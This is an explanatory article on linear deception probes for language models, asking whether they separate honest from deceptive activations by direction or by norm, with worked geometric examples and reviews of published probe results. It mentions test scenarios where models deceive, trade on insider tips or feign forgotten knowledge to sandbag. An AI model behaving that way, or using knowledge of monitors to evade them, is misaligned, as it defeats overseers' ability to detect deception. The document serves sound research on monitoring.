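# Do probes separate honest from deceptive activations by direction or by magnitude?

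## What does a deception probe measure, and what do "direction" and "magnitude" mean?

A deception probe is a small classifier that scores how deceptive a language model is being, based on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Researchers want such a tool because a model might write harmless-looking text while its internal reasoning is misaligned, as Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. The simplest probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. On several test sets, they separate honest answers from deceptive ones almost perfectly.

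The numbers in each activation form a vector, which has a direction and a length, or magnitude. Deceptive vectors could differ from honest ones in direction, in length, or in both. A linear probe can in principle pick up either difference, so we can't tell from its accuracy which one it picked up.

### Activations, the residual stream and normalisation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called an activation. In a transformer, the design used by almost all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which passes from the first layer to the last. Deception probes usually take their input from the residual stream. Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and its residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token.

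We can picture such a list as an arrow in a space of 8,192 dimensions. The arrow's length, or norm, is |h| = √(h₁² + h₂² + …). Dividing an activation by its norm gives an arrow of length one that keeps only the direction. In two dimensions, the activation (3, 4) has norm 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), while (6, 8) has norm 10 and the same direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) splits residual-stream activations this way to study direction and norm separately.

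Each layer of a Llama-type model contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The model normalises the input to both blocks, an arrangement that *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) calls "pre-norm". RMSNorm divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, which removes its overall length, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Only the copy that enters the block is normalised. The residual stream keeps its length, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes that nothing caps that length in pre-norm models. A probe on the raw residual stream therefore has access to the activation's length, while the next block receives only the normalised activation, which bears on whether the model itself could use that length.

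### From activation to score

A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate of the activation, plus a constant:

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trace the method to Alain and Bengio, who trained such classifiers on image-recognition networks. The usual training method is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones score low. A simpler method skips this adjustment and uses the average deceptive activation minus the average honest activation as the weights.

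The score also has a geometric form:

s = |w| |h| cos θ + b

Here θ is the angle between the weight vector and the activation. Since |w| and b are the same for every activation, all differences in score come from |h| cos θ. Take |w| = 1 and b = 0. An activation of length 10 whose angle to the weight vector has cosine 0.1 scores 1. If its length doubles and the angle stays put, it scores 2. If the length stays at 10 and the activation turns until the cosine is 0.2, it also scores 2, and nobody could tell from the score which of these happened. (When the cosine is negative, extra length pushes the score down instead of up.)

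Researchers mostly summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive example scores above a random honest one. A value of 0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect, and 0.96 means that the deceptive example scores higher in 96 of 100 random pairings. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so scaling them all by |w| or shifting them all by b doesn't affect it, and only |h| cos θ matters. A working monitor also needs a threshold, which AUROC doesn't include, so papers often add a detection rate: the share of deceptive answers the probe catches when the threshold is set to flag, say, 1% of honest answers.

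### Three quantities that people call "magnitude"

Here, "magnitude" means the norm of an individual activation, |h|, and the question is whether this norm is typically larger or smaller when the model deceives. Two other quantities are also called "magnitude".

The size of the mean difference is the distance between the average honest and the average deceptive activation. It can be large even when all activations have the same norm, or length. If every honest activation is (10, 0) and every deceptive one is (0, 10), all have norm 10, yet the class averages lie about 14 apart. The size can also depend heavily on where it is measured. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) contrasts short-term with long-term choices in a Qwen3 model and uses the contrast as a vector for steering, which means altering activations while the model runs. That vector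 had length 2.62 when the researchers took activations at a fixed newline after the prompt, and 30.30 when they took them at the last token of the choice itself. The two kinds of choice therefore lie much further apart at the second position, but this doesn't mean that activations for either kind are longer than for the other.

"Magnitude" can also refer to the spread of a class, meaning how widely its activations scatter around their average. A class's average squared norm equals the squared length of its mean activation plus its total variance, so one class can have a larger average squared norm than another simply because it is more scattered. But two classes with different spreads can also have the same average squared norm, when a shorter mean offsets the larger spread.

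### The standard example

Much of the later literature starts from the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built for Llama-3.3-70B. They tested two training sets. The first pairs instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, a design from Zou and colleagues (2023), and the second contains simple role-play scenarios. Three later papers reuse the instruction design and show how it works.

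The researcher takes a true statement and presents it to the model twice as the model's own answer. In the default wording in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), one copy follows the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other follows the same sentence with "a deceptive person". Because the researcher supplies the answer's words, they are identical in both copies and only the instruction differs. The researcher also withholds the last five tokens from the probe, so it gets, for example, "The blue whale is the…", which could still end truthfully or falsely. Researchers hope that the activations at this point reflect which way the model intends to finish the sentence, and that the probe cannot succeed by checking whether the statement is true. Bajwa and Poesio use the same design with their own prompts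 and make their pairs from 306 true facts.

The probe uses activations from layer 22 of the model's 80 layers. Bajwa and Poesio say they reproduce the original settings exactly. They standardise each coordinate to mean zero and variance one, then fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. At test time the probe scores every token of an answer, and the answer's score is the average of its token scores.

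The probe was tested on more than unfinished facts. In their lay summary, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list a chatbot that plays a dishonest car salesman, a trading bot that secretly uses insider tips, and a model that pretends during an exam to have forgotten dangerous knowledge. The probe's AUROCs on the evaluation sets ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms on ordinary chat, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

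*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports an independent reproduction with an AUROC of 0.963 on the role-play set, close to the original 0.964 given by Bajwa and Poesio. The reproduction used 1,000 ordinary chat responses to set the threshold and caught 86.7% of the deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate. The paper describes this as a match, but 86.7% is below the 95–99% in the original abstract, so that range probably does not hold on every test set.

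In a summary of its own study, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), the safety organisation Apollo Research reports that GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes by reading the transcripts, even though the team had put more work into the probes. The probe method also does not always work in other settings. Natarajan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, with the default prompts on one benchmark for a smaller model. The label "deceptive" is also open to dispute. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome, and they doubt that a model playing a liar in a fictional scenario clearly qualifies.

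### Does the preprocessing remove differences in length?

One might expect the standardising step to settle the matter, because it sounds as if it puts all activations on an equal footing. It does so for coordinates, but not for examples. For coordinate i, the researcher computes the mean mᵢ and the standard deviation dᵢ over the whole training set and replaces hᵢ with (hᵢ − mᵢ)/dᵢ. The probe's score becomes

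s = Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − mᵢ)/dᵢ + b

which one can rearrange into w′·h + b′, with w′ᵢ = wᵢ/dᵢ and b′ = b − Σ wᵢmᵢ/dᵢ. This is again an ordinary linear probe on the raw activation. Standardising changes which weights the training favours, since the penalty now treats all coordinates alike, but the formula with |h| cos θ applies as before.

For example, suppose that half the training activations are honest and equal to (3, 4), while the other half are deceptive and equal to (6, 8), so the two groups differ only in length. The coordinate means are 4.5 and 6, and the standard deviations are 1.5 and 2, so standardising turns the honest activations into (−1, −1) and the deceptive ones into (1, 1). Both groups now have the same length and point in opposite directions. Standardising has turned the difference in length into a difference in direction from the new origin, which is the average of the data, and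 a linear probe separates the two groups perfectly.

So a claim about direction needs a stated origin. Zero is the natural origin for comparing direction with magnitude, because an activation's magnitude is its norm, which is its distance from zero.

Dividing each activation by its own norm would instead turn both groups into (0.6, 0.8), so no classifier could separate them. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* explains that a probe's weights can absorb the centring and fixed scaling of coordinates in layer normalisation, a close relative of RMSNorm, but that no fixed linear map can reproduce a rescaling that depends on the individual token.

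The norm of each token's activation also affects a score averaged over tokens. The average score of an answer with n tokens is (1/n) Σ |w′| |hₜ| cos θₜ + b′, so a token whose activation has four times the norm counts four times as much at the same angle. This could contribute to a failure that Apollo Research lists, in which an answer's average score is wrong although the scores of its tokens look reasonable.

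The AUROCs of 0.96 and above are therefore compatible with a difference in direction, a difference in length, or a mixture.

### Why it matters which one it is

Norms vary for reasons unrelated to honesty. The most extreme example is the first token of a text, whose norm in GPT-2 models is typically close to ten times that of other tokens, according to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) gives a peak of 310× for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 2. A probe that scores only the answer avoids the first token but still scores punctuation, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that delimiters such as periods and newlines can produce very large activations in much the same way. The amount of variation also depends on the model family. Aparin and Gaintseva found fairly uniform norms in the middle and later layers of Llama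 and Qwen models, but much larger variation across most layers of Gemma.

The training pairs control for much of this. Both copies contain the same words, so any difference in norm would have to come from the instruction, or from a slight shift in position if one instruction has more tokens. The role-play test set lacks this control. Bajwa and Poesio describe it as 371 scenarios, each pairing an honest answer with a deceptive one that is worded differently. If the deceptive answers contained more line breaks, for example, their norms could differ for that reason alone, and a probe sensitive to norm would appear to detect deception when it was responding to formatting.

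The answer also affects which detector to build. If length separated honest from deceptive activations, a threshold on each token's activation norm might be enough. This would require no trained weight vector, but someone would have to recalibrate the threshold for each model and layer and test it under changes of format and prompt. If direction separates them, it makes sense to divide every activation by its norm before scoring, because this discards nothing useful and keeps a few tokens with very large activations from dominating the average. If both matter, normalizing would lose some accuracy, and whether it is still worthwhile depends on whether the length difference persists outside the probe's training data.

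## Can a linear probe separate two classes by magnitude alone?

A linear probe can separate two classes by magnitude alone, as long as the average honest activation is not zero. A probe's score depends on an activation's magnitude as well as its direction, so a working probe does not show that honest and deceptive activations point in different directions.

### Scaling moves the mean, unless the mean is zero

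Suppose that deception does nothing except lengthen activations, so that every deceptive activation is c times an honest one. If the average honest activation is m, the average deceptive one is cm, and the mean difference is

cm − m = (c − 1)m

Suppose honest activations have mean m, and deception multiplies each activation by c without changing its direction. The difference between the class means then lies along m. A probe with weights m/|m| gives honest activations an average score of |m| and deceptive ones an average of c|m|. With |m| = 100 and c = 1.05, the averages are 100 and 105. If the scores vary little around these averages, a threshold at 102.5 classifies nearly every activation correctly.

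If m is zero, (c − 1)m is zero for any c. For example, if honest activations scatter evenly around the origin, doubling their lengths moves the ones on the right further right and the ones on the left further left, so the average score stays the same for any choice of weights. *LEACE* (2023), which develops a method for erasing concepts from activations, proves that when the class means are equal, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, including the one logistic regression minimises. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. A linear predictor therefore does no better than it would if every activation were replaced with its class mean, and if the means are equal, it would then get the same input every time.

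The theorem concerns loss, but AUROC measures ranking, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal. For example, if a third of honest activations score 2 and the rest score −1, their mean is zero, and doubling them gives deceptive scores of 4 and −2 with the same mean. A random deceptive activation then outranks a random honest one only if it scores 4, which happens a third of the time, so the AUROC is 0.33, or 0.67 after flipping the sign of the weights. The example requires asymmetric scores, because the AUROC is exactly 0.5 when the classes are symmetric. Even with unlimited data, logistic regression would not find the 0.67 probe, because a constant guess already minimises its loss.

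### Three cases on two axes

A small example puts numbers on this. Let honest activations have just two coordinates, which vary independently and follow bell curves, with mean (100, 0) and standard deviation 1 on each axis. Deceptive activations could differ from them in several ways:

- Case A multiplies every activation by 1.05. The mean moves to (105, 0) and the standard deviation becomes 1.05.
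- Case B moves the mean to (100, 5) and leaves the spread alone. This turns the mean by about 2.9 degrees and barely lengthens it, from 100 to 100.12.
- Case C keeps the mean at (100, 0) and doubles the standard deviation to 2.

To get the AUROC, draw one deceptive and one honest activation at random and subtract the honest score from the deceptive one. The result again follows a bell curve. Its mean is the gap between the two average scores, and its variance is the sum of the two score variances, v₀ for honest and v₁ for deceptive. The chance that it is positive is

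AUROC = Φ(gap / √(v₀ + v₁))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The gap and the variances both depend on the probe's weights. Su and Liu found the best weights for combining medical test results, which *AucPR*, a paper on disease prediction, gives as (Σ₀ + Σ₁)⁻¹δ. Here δ = m₁ − m₀ is the difference between the class means, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the classes' covariance matrices, which record how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* gives the AUROC that these weights achieve as Φ(√(δᵀ(Σ₀ + Σ₁)⁻¹δ)). In cases A and B, the means differ on only one axis and the axes vary independently, so the best probe uses only that axis. In case C, the gap is zero for all weights.

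| Case | Deceptive mean | Gap / √(v₀ + v₁) | Best linear AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: longer | (105, 0) | 5 / √(1² + 1.05²) = 3.45 | 0.9997 |
| B: turned | (100, 5) | 5 / √(1² + 1²) = 3.54 | 0.9998 |
| C: more scattered | (100, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, with honest spread 5 along the mean | (105, 0) | 5 / √(5² + 5.25²) = 0.69 | 0.75 |

The values 0.9997 and 0.9998 are not enough to tell a change of length from a change of angle. In case C the deceptive variance is four times the honest variance, but a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, still does no better than chance. A classifier that measures the distance from (100, 0) reaches an AUROC of 0.8 on the same data, and 0.98 when the data has ten such axes instead of two.

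The last row of the table repeats case A with more variation in the honest activations. Their standard deviation along the mean is now 5, so making them 5% longer shifts them by only about one standard deviation, and the AUROC falls to about 0.75. A spread of this size is realistic, since *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports norms with standard deviations between 1.7% and 8.5% of their average in the later layers of four models.

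We can also calculate the difference in norm needed to produce the AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported. With a spread of 5%, norm alone would produce an AUROC of 0.96 if deceptive activations had norms about 13% larger than honest ones, and 0.999 if they were about 25% larger. Averaging scores over an answer's tokens would lower both percentages to the extent that it evens out the variation in norm. Still, if norm alone explained these results, the difference should be easy to see.

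### Splitting the mean difference into length and angle

In real data, the mean difference will rarely lie exactly along the honest mean or exactly across it. We can split it into a part for each. Let u = m₀/|m₀| be the direction of the honest mean. Then

parallel part = (δ·u)u

perpendicular part = δ − (δ·u)u

The parallel part changes the length of the mean, and the perpendicular part changes its angle. The parts have sizes 5 and 0 in case A, and 0 and 5 in case B. If the deceptive mean were (104, 3), the parts would have sizes 4 and 3, and the mean would be about 4% longer and turned by 1.7 degrees.

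This reading works for shifts that are small compared with the mean itself. Moving the mean from (100, 0) to (0, 100), for example, doesn't change its length, yet the parallel part of the shift is −100. For shifts that large, it is better to compare |m₀| with |m₁| and measure the angle between the two means directly.

The sizes of the parallel and perpendicular parts of the mean difference can mislead about what the probe uses, because how much a gap helps depends on its size relative to the spread along it. Suppose the mean difference is (5, 5) and both classes have standard deviation 5 along the mean and 1 across it. By size, the difference is half length and half angle. But the parallel part alone gives an AUROC of 0.76, while the perpendicular part alone gives 0.9998. Su and Liu's formula weights the perpendicular axis 25 times as heavily as the parallel one, and dropping the parallel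 axis would barely lower the AUROC. So it makes sense to divide each part by the standard deviation along it before comparing them.

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar procedure for another purpose. The researchers computed the average difference between activations under two instructions and removed its component along the direction that separates "True" answers from "False" ones. They then measured each activation's position along the remaining direction, in standard deviations. They warn that other forms of answer information can remain. Similarly, removing the component along the honest mean does not remove all information about an activation's norm.

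One might try a shortcut and check whether the probe's weight vector points along the honest mean. This can go wrong when the coordinates vary together. Suppose that the means differ only across the honest mean, by 5, and that both coordinates contain the same random disturbance with standard deviation 5, plus independent noise with standard deviation 1. The perpendicular coordinate on its own gives an AUROC of 0.76. The best probe subtracts nearly the same amount of the parallel coordinate, which cancels the shared disturbance, and gets 0.99. Its weight vector has a large component along the honest mean even though the class means do not differ there at all. (A logistic regression probe can find a better direction than the line between the class means for exactly this kind of reason, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the two as separate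 measurements.)

In high dimensions, it matters whether a parallel mean difference arises because deception multiplies the whole activation or because it adds a fixed amount along the honest mean. Suppose honest activations have 8,192 coordinates, as in Llama-3.3-70B, with a standard deviation of 1 on each and a mean of length 100. A typical honest activation then has a norm of about 135, because scatter over so many coordinates adds up. Multiplying it by 1.05 raises the norm to 142 and leaves its direction unchanged. Adding 5 along the mean raises the norm to 139 and also turns the activation slightly, raising the cosine of its angle to the mean from 0.741 to 0.757. The mean difference is the same in both cases, but dividing each activation by its norm would remove the difference completely only in the case of multiplication. Telling the two cases apart therefore requires examining individual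 activations as well as splitting the mean difference into components.

### Subtracting the honest mean changes the answer

So far we have measured all lengths from zero. Subtracting the honest mean, (100, 0), from every activation doesn't change the best AUROCs, because it shifts all of a probe's scores by the same amount, but it does change how we describe the two cases. Honest activations now scatter around (0, 0), while deceptive activations scatter around (5, 0) in case A and (0, 5) in case B. Both cases are now shifts in a direction, and they differ only by a 90-degree rotation and the slightly larger spread in case A.

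Case C is now the pure scaling from the first argument, with a mean of zero and every deviation doubled. It is the only one of the three cases in which a linear probe cannot separate the classes. It is also the only one in which the classes differ only in length when measured from this origin.

Centring the data also changes the lengths. Honest activations lie 1.25 from the new origin on average, while deceptive ones in cases A and B lie about 5.1 away. A classifier that uses only lengths would now do very well on case B. Before centring, it would have done little better than guessing, because it would have had to distinguish 100 from 100.12 with a spread of 1. Anyone reporting an experiment on norms therefore has to say whether the data were centred first.

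Researchers who steer models often centre the activations. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) observes that activations are typically offset from the origin in a consistent direction. To compute a steering vector, it averages the activations on examples of a desired behaviour and subtracts the average over a broader dataset. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) justifies the subtraction by arguing that the offset encodes nothing specific to the task and dilutes the steering vector. On this view, directions should be measured from the common mean rather than from the origin.

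When a deception study subtracts one class's average activation from the other's, the part of this background offset that both classes share cancels. In case A, the deceptive class has 5% more of the offset, and this extra 5% is the entire mean difference. Discarding the offset as uninformative would therefore discard the only thing that separates the classes.

Either origin is valid. Zero suits questions about the raw norm, while the honest mean or a general average is more natural for asking how deceptive activations differ from ordinary ones.

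### Do real activations share a large mean?

Case A depends on an honest mean that is well away from zero. It is well established that activations often have a common mean, a property called anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes it as activations concentrating in a narrow cone, with high cosine similarity even between unrelated texts. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found it at some layers of almost every transformer tested, including models for speech and images.

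Its strength varies a lot between models, though. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared activations from different prompts and found average cosines of around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 for Pythia. If we scale each activation to length one, the average cosine between independently drawn pairs equals the squared length of the mean activation. The mean therefore has a length of about 0.45 in the Llama and Mistral models and about 0.89 in Pythia. A length of 1 would mean that all activations point the same way.

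*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) measured the length of the mean activation relative to the total spread over all coordinates, after normalising each token. This ratio was below 1 for GPT-2, but about 8 in a middle layer of the protein model ESM3 and about 15 in AlphaFold3. The 454 combinations of model and layer in the study include few language models and none from the Llama family.

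A modest ratio doesn't rule out separation by length, even though the ratio in the two-axis example is about 71. If the example had 8,192 coordinates instead of two, with the mean unchanged and the standard deviation still 1 on each coordinate, the ratio would drop to 1.1, but the best AUROC in case A would still be 0.9997. The extra coordinates add to the total spread but not to the spread along the mean, and a probe with enough training data learns to ignore them.

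Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, found that the common mean in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, generally grew relative to the typical activation length during training, most clearly in early and middle layers. Late in training, nearly all tokens in the deepest layer had a positive cosine with the mean direction. Their main figure uses inputs to the feed-forward block, which in this kind of model are usually normalised copies of the residual stream, whereas deception probes read the raw residual stream.

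These studies did not measure the average honest activation in a deception dataset, which the scaling argument depends on. That average is probably larger, relative to the spread of the activations, than the average over general text, because the examples share an instruction template and a format. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* similarly explains why another group saw cosines rise over the layers of Llama, by noting that the group had compared activations within a single prompt, which depend on the same tokens. On current evidence, the condition for case A is plausible for the usual probes, and anyone with the training activations could check it in minutes.

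### What the linear representation hypothesis says about length

Many researchers expect concepts to be directions because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit Elhage and colleagues (2022) with popularising the hypothesis in this form. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) gives a version that includes magnitude, in which orientation determines which concept is present and magnitude along that direction goes with the concept's intensity. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a larger value tends to mean more of the property for gradable properties such as loudness, but this does not hold for every feature.

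"Magnitude along a direction" is one coordinate of the activation, though, and not its norm. Suppose that deception adds s units along a direction v of length one. The new squared norm is

|h + sv|² = |h|² + 2s(h·v) + s²

For |h| = 100 and s = 5, the norm becomes 105 if v points along h, 95 if it points the opposite way, and 100.12 if it is perpendicular. Aparin and Gaintseva note that steering by adding a vector changes both the direction and the norm of an activation. The hypothesis therefore doesn't predict whether deceptive activations will be longer, shorter or about the same length.

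A successful probe also supports only part of the hypothesis. Park and colleagues, as described by Lee and colleagues, separate three claims: that all pairs of examples for a concept differ within a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. A deception probe with a high AUROC bears on the second claim. Park and colleagues proved that the three coincide under a suitable definition of angles and lengths, but the proof applies only to a model's last layer, and the standard deception probe reads layer 22 of 80. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes a similar point about image models, where classes can be linearly separable without a consistent direction for manipulating the concept.

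Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that GRUs, an older kind of recurrent network, can represent a token's position by distance from a centre, in concentric layers like an onion. The survey lists this result among the counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, which says that all features are directions, whereas the weak form says only that some are. The evidence is from recurrent networks, so it doesn't show that transformers store deception this way. But if one did, with the layers centred on zero, a linear probe would fail for the same reason as in case C, while measuring the norm would work.

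## What can a variance ratio show?

Papers on truth and deception probes often report a ratio of variances. This ratio is weak evidence about whether the probes separate activations by direction or by magnitude, because activations can move far from zero, and so change their norms, without becoming more spread out.

It doesn't help that several different statistics go by similar names.

### Three statistics with similar names

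The class variance ratio compares how widely the two classes scatter:

class variance ratio = V₁ / V₀

The variance ratio is V₁/V₀, where V₁ is the total variance of the deceptive activations (their average squared distance from their mean) and V₀ is the same for the honest ones. It can also be computed along a single axis. A ratio of 4 means that deceptive activations scatter twice as far from their mean as honest ones do, 0.25 means the reverse, and a value near 1 means that the two scatter about equally. The ratio doesn't depend on the distance between the class means, so the classes could overlap or be far apart at any value.

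The between-to-within ratio, or Fisher ratio, does use that distance:

between-to-within ratio = |m₁ − m₀|² / (V₀ + V₁)

Along a single axis this becomes R = gap² / (v₀ + v₁), and if the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(√R). A ratio of 0 means that the means coincide, and a high ratio means that they lie far apart relative to the scatter. A ratio of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.84 and marks no special threshold. The lowest and highest AUROCs in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' results, 0.96 and 0.999, would correspond to ratios of about 3.1 and 9.5 along the probe direction. Above that, the ratio can keep growing while the AUROC barely rises. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026), for example, reports Fisher ratios of 3.2 to 767 for models with mostly near-perfect probes.

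The variance share describes one direction v of length one:

variance share = Var(v·h) / V

V is the total variance of all activations, with both classes pooled. A share near one means that the activations vary almost entirely along that direction. With 8,192 coordinates, the average axis has a share of 1/8,192, or 0.012%, so even 1% is a lot for one direction. The formula doesn't use the honest and deceptive labels, so a direction can have a high share because the texts differ in topic or length.

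The share also differs from the weight that a probe places on a direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which studies probes for continuous quantities, defines a probe's "mass" on a principal component as that component's share of the squared weights. (Principal components are perpendicular axes, ordered by how much of the variance lies along them.) A probe can put a large weight on an axis with very little variance, because the best linear weights tend to be larger on axes along which each class varies little.

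Finally, a paper may use "variance explained" for the variance of something other than activations. Natarajan and colleagues trained deception probes with many combinations of instructions, facts, layers and token selections to find which choice affected AUROC most. The honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer. These percentages describe differences between probes, so they can't show how activations are arranged.

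### The ratios for the three cases

In the two-coordinate example, honest activations have mean (100, 0) and standard deviation 1 on each axis. Case A multiplies them by 1.05, case B moves their mean to (100, 5), and case C doubles their standard deviation. The table also includes a variant of case A that adds 5 to the first coordinate, which moves the mean to (105, 0) without changing the standard deviation. The between-to-within ratios use the axis on which the means differ.

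| Case | Class variance ratio | Between-to-within ratio | Length of deceptive mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: multiplied by 1.05 | 1.10 | 25 / (1 + 1.10) = 11.9 | 105 |
| Variant of A: 5 added along the mean | 1.00 | 25 / (1 + 1) = 12.5 | 105 |
| B: turned | 1.00 | 25 / (1 + 1) = 12.5 | 100.12 |
| C: more scattered | 4.00 | 0 | 100 |

A class variance ratio near one does not rule out a separation by magnitude. In case A the ratio is only 1.10, although a difference in length separates the classes almost perfectly, and in the variant it is exactly 1.00.

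Case C has by far the most striking class variance ratio, but it is the only case where a linear probe can't separate the classes. A norm-only probe might still use the difference in spread. With 8,192 coordinates instead of two, honest activations would have norms of about 135, and the more scattered deceptive ones would have norms of about 207. A class variance ratio of 4 would then be a good reason to look at the norms, even if it were unrelated to why a linear probe worked.

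The between-to-within ratio shows which cases a linear probe can separate, but it is about 12 whether the activations have grown longer or changed direction. The variant of A and case B have exactly the same values for both ratios. Once we subtract the honest mean, they differ only by a 90-degree rotation. Shifting or rotating a whole dataset doesn't change its total variances or the distance between its class means, so no formula built only from these quantities can distinguish the two.

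The lengths of the class means distinguish the two cases. The mean deceptive activation has length 105 in case A and 100.12 in case B, compared with 100 for the mean honest activation. These lengths take no more work to compute than the variances.

The variance share doesn't distinguish the two cases either. If we pool equal numbers of honest and deceptive activations, the axis on which the means differ accounts for 87% of the variance in case A and 88% in case B. The share is also a poor measure of how good the probe is. If we increase the number of coordinates to 8,192 and keep the scatter in each the same, the share in case A falls from 87% to 0.08%, while the best linear AUROC stays at 0.9997.

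### What averaging over dimensions does

Published between-to-within ratios usually cover all coordinates of a layer, and the definitions vary. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a study of how models represent true and false statements, give this formula for a layer:

R = (|m_true − m|² + |m_false − m|²) / (V_true + V_false)

Here m is the mean of all activations, and the squared distances are averages over coordinates. When the classes are the same size, m lies halfway between the class means, so each distance is half the gap. This makes the numerator half the squared gap and the ratio half the value given by the version above, so the same data could produce a ratio of 6 in one paper and 12 in another.

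The number of coordinates makes a much bigger difference. In case A, the formula gives 5.9 on the axis that separates the classes, but about 0.0007 when averaged over 8,192 coordinates, only one of which separates them. A reader who saw 0.0007 might conclude that the classes overlap completely, even though a linear probe could separate them almost perfectly. So the averaged ratio is useful for comparing layers of the same model, but its absolute size is a poor measure of how separable the classes are.

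The ratio can also miss separation that depends on several coordinates together. In an earlier example, two coordinates shared a random disturbance, which a probe could cancel by subtracting one from the other. In the single-axis form of that example, the between-to-within ratio is 0.48 on the coordinate where the means differ, but 6.4 along the best probe direction. Measuring how well a linear probe separates the classes therefore requires computing the ratio along the probe direction. It also requires examples that the probe hasn't seen in training, because a probe with 8,192 weights and a few hundred training examples can separate them perfectly even if the labels are random.

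Chance also raises the ratio, because the sample means of two identical classes always differ a little. With n examples per class, this difference alone produces a total between-to-within ratio of about 1/n. With 100 examples per class, that is 0.01, about seven times the true ratio of 0.0015 in the 8,192-coordinate version of case A. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the ratio would show how much of it is due to chance.

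### How precisely can we measure a class variance ratio?

Variances are surprisingly hard to estimate. Suppose a researcher measures n honest and n deceptive activations along one axis, both classes follow bell curves, and the activations are independent. The 95% interval for the true ratio then runs from the observed ratio divided by a factor f to the observed ratio multiplied by f, where approximately

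f = exp(3.92 / √(n − 1))

With 100 examples per class, f is about 1.48, so an observed ratio of 1.00 is compatible with true ratios from 0.68 to 1.48. With 1,000 examples per class, f is about 1.13, and the range narrows to 0.88–1.13. For the role-play test set, which has 371 scenarios, f would be about 1.23 if each answer contributed one activation.

A difference in length is much easier to detect by comparing means than by comparing variances. None of these samples is large enough to reliably distinguish the variance ratio of 1.10 in case A from one, which would take about 1,600 examples per class. But the shift of the mean is obvious with 100 examples per class, because the gap of 5 is more than 30 times its standard error. Even in the harder version of case A, where the honest activations have a standard deviation of 5 along the mean, the gap is still about seven times its standard error.

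Real data can have heavier tails along an axis than a bell curve, in which case a few extreme values have a large effect on the variance. With a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 9 instead of the bell curve's 3, the factors rise to about 2.2 for 100 examples per class and 1.28 for 1,000. Treating each token as a separate example doesn't fix this. Tokens from the same answer tend to resemble each other, so 10,000 tokens from 100 answers may provide little more information than the 100 answers.

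Summing the variances over many coordinates should make the estimate more accurate if many of them contribute similar amounts and vary fairly independently, because the errors then partly cancel. Coordinates in language models often don't meet these conditions.

### A few large coordinates can dominate the total

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which probes 25 language models for grammatical information, counts how many principal components it takes to cover 90% of the variance in activations. In the middle layers of three GPT-2 models, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, one component is enough. Gemma-2-2B needs 794 out of 2,304, and Llama-3.1-8B needs 2,051 out of 4,096.

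The collapse to one component coincided with a few extremely large coordinates. The largest absolute value in Qwen2.5-1.5B's middle layers was about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Linear probes still accurately identified grammatical forms such as plurals and past tenses. The English data had eight such forms, and a single axis could hardly separate eight categories, so the probes must have relied mainly on the other 10% of the variance.

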